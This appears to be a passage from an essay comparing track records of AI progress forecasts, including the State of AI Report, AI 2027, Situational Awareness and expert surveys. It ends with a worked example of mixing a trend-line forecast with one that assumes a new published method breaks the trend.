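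The longest record comes from the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the following year. The report has graded 69 of its own predictions, from the 2018 to 2025 editions, as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits earn half credit. In the editions up to 2024, the 16 predictions about research earned 63%, compared with 59% for all topics, but with so few predictions the difference could easily be chance.

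The State of AI Report identifies timing as the most common fault in its predictions. In 2023, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year, and it had to mark this a miss, although the prediction later came true. Forecasters who use research papers also struggle with timing, as the 30 months between the paper on self-taught reasoning and o1 show. The record is less useful for comparing the two approaches. The report grades its own predictions, attaches no probabilities, and chooses events it considers unusual, so we can't tell how well extending trends would have predicted the same events.

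*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is closer to a research-based forecast. It describes how AI might automate AI research and includes numerical predictions for 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the quantitative measures had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a change the scenario placed 12 months ahead would take about 18 months.

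The individual scores varied widely. Revenue exceeded the scenario's forecast, while coding uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up programmers, scored 17%. One of the graders explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the uplift score was mostly due to the team changing its estimate of the level of uplift, not of its growth rate. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's own blog, a reader pointed out that uplift data are too sparse to judge by, and that users of Opus 4.6 had reported speed-ups from 30% to 700%.

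The team overestimated progress in 2025 but underestimated it in 2026, though its members' reading habits had not changed. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, moved his median date for the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give up AI coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new time-horizon data and recent models. Even so, in August no member of the team gave more than a 4% chance to progress as fast as METR measured at Anthropic that autumn.

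*Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) grades the eight main predictions in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, the June 2024 essay that anticipated longer reasoning. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The prediction it rates as wrong was that openly available models would fade.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

Research can also give reasons to expect slower progress. The most careful argument of this kind concerns the compute that laboratories use for reinforcement learning, which started as a small part of the total and so could grow much faster than the rest. For example, if reinforcement learning took 1% of a laboratory's training compute and grew tenfold every six months while the total doubled, its share would rise to 5%, then 25%, and would have to reach 125% after 18 months. Its growth must therefore slow to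 the pace of the total before then. If the rapid gains since 2024 came from this scaling, they should slow too.

Epoch AI published a forecast along these lines in May 2025, and early in 2026 other analysts expected a return to the older pace in 2026 or 2027. Scores have not shown this slowdown so far. The frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose in a straight line from September 2024 to September 2026, and the November record was above the line. On METR's measure, the older pace of one doubling every seven months would have raised the record from 4.8 hours to about 6 hours by February 2026. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that, though its interval is too wide to rule out 6 hours.

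The deadline for the forecasts that named 2027 has not passed, and their arithmetic on compute may well be right. The prediction of scores from compute is less reliable. METR found that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration in 2026, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. A forecaster who had read only about reinforcement learning would have missed that source of progress. Steinhardt's 2022 list of possible improvements to Minerva had a similar gap.

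### Access, optimism, effort and selection

Forecasters who read papers may do well because they have private information, not because they are skilled at reading papers, and this makes a comparison of methods less informative. The forecaster who abstained from questions on MMLU because they already knew GPT-4's score participated in both the 2022 tournament and the Hypermind contest. Other experts may have known the score and answered anyway, and MMLU is one of the two questions on which the experts' advantage was largest. Readers of Steinhardt's evaluation disagreed about whether abstaining was right. One wanted prediction markets to use inside information because it makes them more accurate, and another replied that using it betrays whoever shared it in confidence.

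General optimism is harder to rule out. The climate questions suggest that it explains some of the experts' advantage in 2022. But in the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmarks than people who expected it later. The difference was well within chance. Three members of the AI Futures Project who shared their results finished 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. A forecaster who always expected fast progress would show the same pattern of results. They did especially well on Cybench, where the typical forecast was too low, and worst on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where their own forecasts were too high.

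Effort probably matters too. In 2022 Steinhardt thought experts were worse than forecasters at predicting benchmarks, but a year later he thought the reverse. He suspected this was partly because his first impression came from hallway conversations, while the later forecasts were formal and had some money at stake. Surveys of researchers support him. In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning experts when a model would be able to write simple Python algorithms, and they expected it in about 2026. It happened in 2021. In mid-2022 they thought a model that could write a good high-school history essay was years away, and ChatGPT came out a few months later. Few people see more papers than these researchers do, but they had less reason to put effort into a long survey than into a contest, and most had probably never practised forecasting.

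Selection bias affects every record in this comparison. Experts who register forecasts are probably better at it than those who don't, and AI Digest recruited mainly through its own followers. Kokotajlo became well known as a forecaster for a 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the essay highly but lists some errors. The essay predicted that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, which happened in 2022, and it predicted a wave of AI propaganda that did not materialise. If many people had written such essays in 2021, the best would look impressive even if all of them had been guessing. Only forecasts that he and others made after they became known are a fair test, and the results of those in 2025 and 2026 were mixed.

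A newer project could separate some of these explanations. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, people in the technology industry, superforecasters and the general public. Panel members can give a reason for each answer, so an analyst could eventually check whether those who cite research forecast better than those who cite past scores. Most of the forecasts are still open. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave a 23% chance to a rapid scenario by 2030, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks, and a 28% chance to a slow one, though one reader objected that the summary did not match the report it came from. The next results of the 2022 tournament are also due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general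 intelligence exists, to which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### Weighting a trend line and a published method

Nobody has to choose one approach. The AI Futures forecasters run several methods separately and combine the results in a weighted mixture. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) they gave most weight to coding uplift, because it is clearer what level of uplift would count as full automation of coding, even though the time horizon is easier to measure. A similar mixture works for a benchmark:

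*f*(*x*) = (1 − *w*) · *f*_trend(*x*) + *w* · *f*_method(*x*)

Here *f*_trend is the probability distribution for the score if the trend continues, *f*_method is the distribution if a published method breaks the trend, and *w* is the chance that it does.

In an invented example, a benchmark's scores rise by 4 points every half-year. Extending the trend gives a forecast of 38% for the seventh half-year after the first reading, with a 90% interval from 32% to 44%. A new paper then reports a large gain on an easier test. If the method carries over to the benchmark, the forecaster expects a score of 46%, 8 points above the trend, with a wider interval from 36% to 56%.

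A forecaster can start the weight *w* from a base rate. Only one of the seven reasoning strategies retested in 2024 later contributed to a break in the form its inventors described, so the starting odds are 1 to 6. Suppose another team has since repeated the gain on a larger model at equal compute, and the forecaster judges that such replications are three times as common for methods that contribute to breaks as for methods that don't. The odds become 3 to 6, so *w* is one third.

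| Forecast | Median | 90% interval | Probability within the point around 38% | Probability within the point around 46% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend alone | 38% | 32–44% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| Method works | 46% | 36–56% | 2.8% | 6.6% |
| Mixture | 40% | 33–52% | 8.2% | 2.8% |

The paper moves the median by less than 2 points but the top of the interval by 8. A forecaster who reports only the median will therefore seem to have ignored the paper.

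The mixture puts only 0.75 times as much probability on 38% as the trend does, but nearly three times as much on 46%. To see when this is worth it, suppose that the score always turns out to be one or the other, and that the break comes with probability *p*. On a logarithmic score, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a forecaster gave to what happened, the two forecasts tie when

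(1 − *p*) · ln 0.75 + *p* · ln 2.9 = 0,

or *p* ≈ 0.21. If methods with this much support lead to a break more than about one time in five, the mixture wins in the long run. If the true rate is still one in seven, the forecaster would have done better to extend the line.

The result therefore depends on the threefold adjustment, which is a judgement about how much weight to give a successful replication. The trend line already includes gains from ordinary new methods, since earlier papers produced some of those 4 points every half-year. A forecaster who adds the expected gain from every promising paper will count the same progress twice, so *w* should cover only a method that seems likely to produce a larger gain than those behind the trend.
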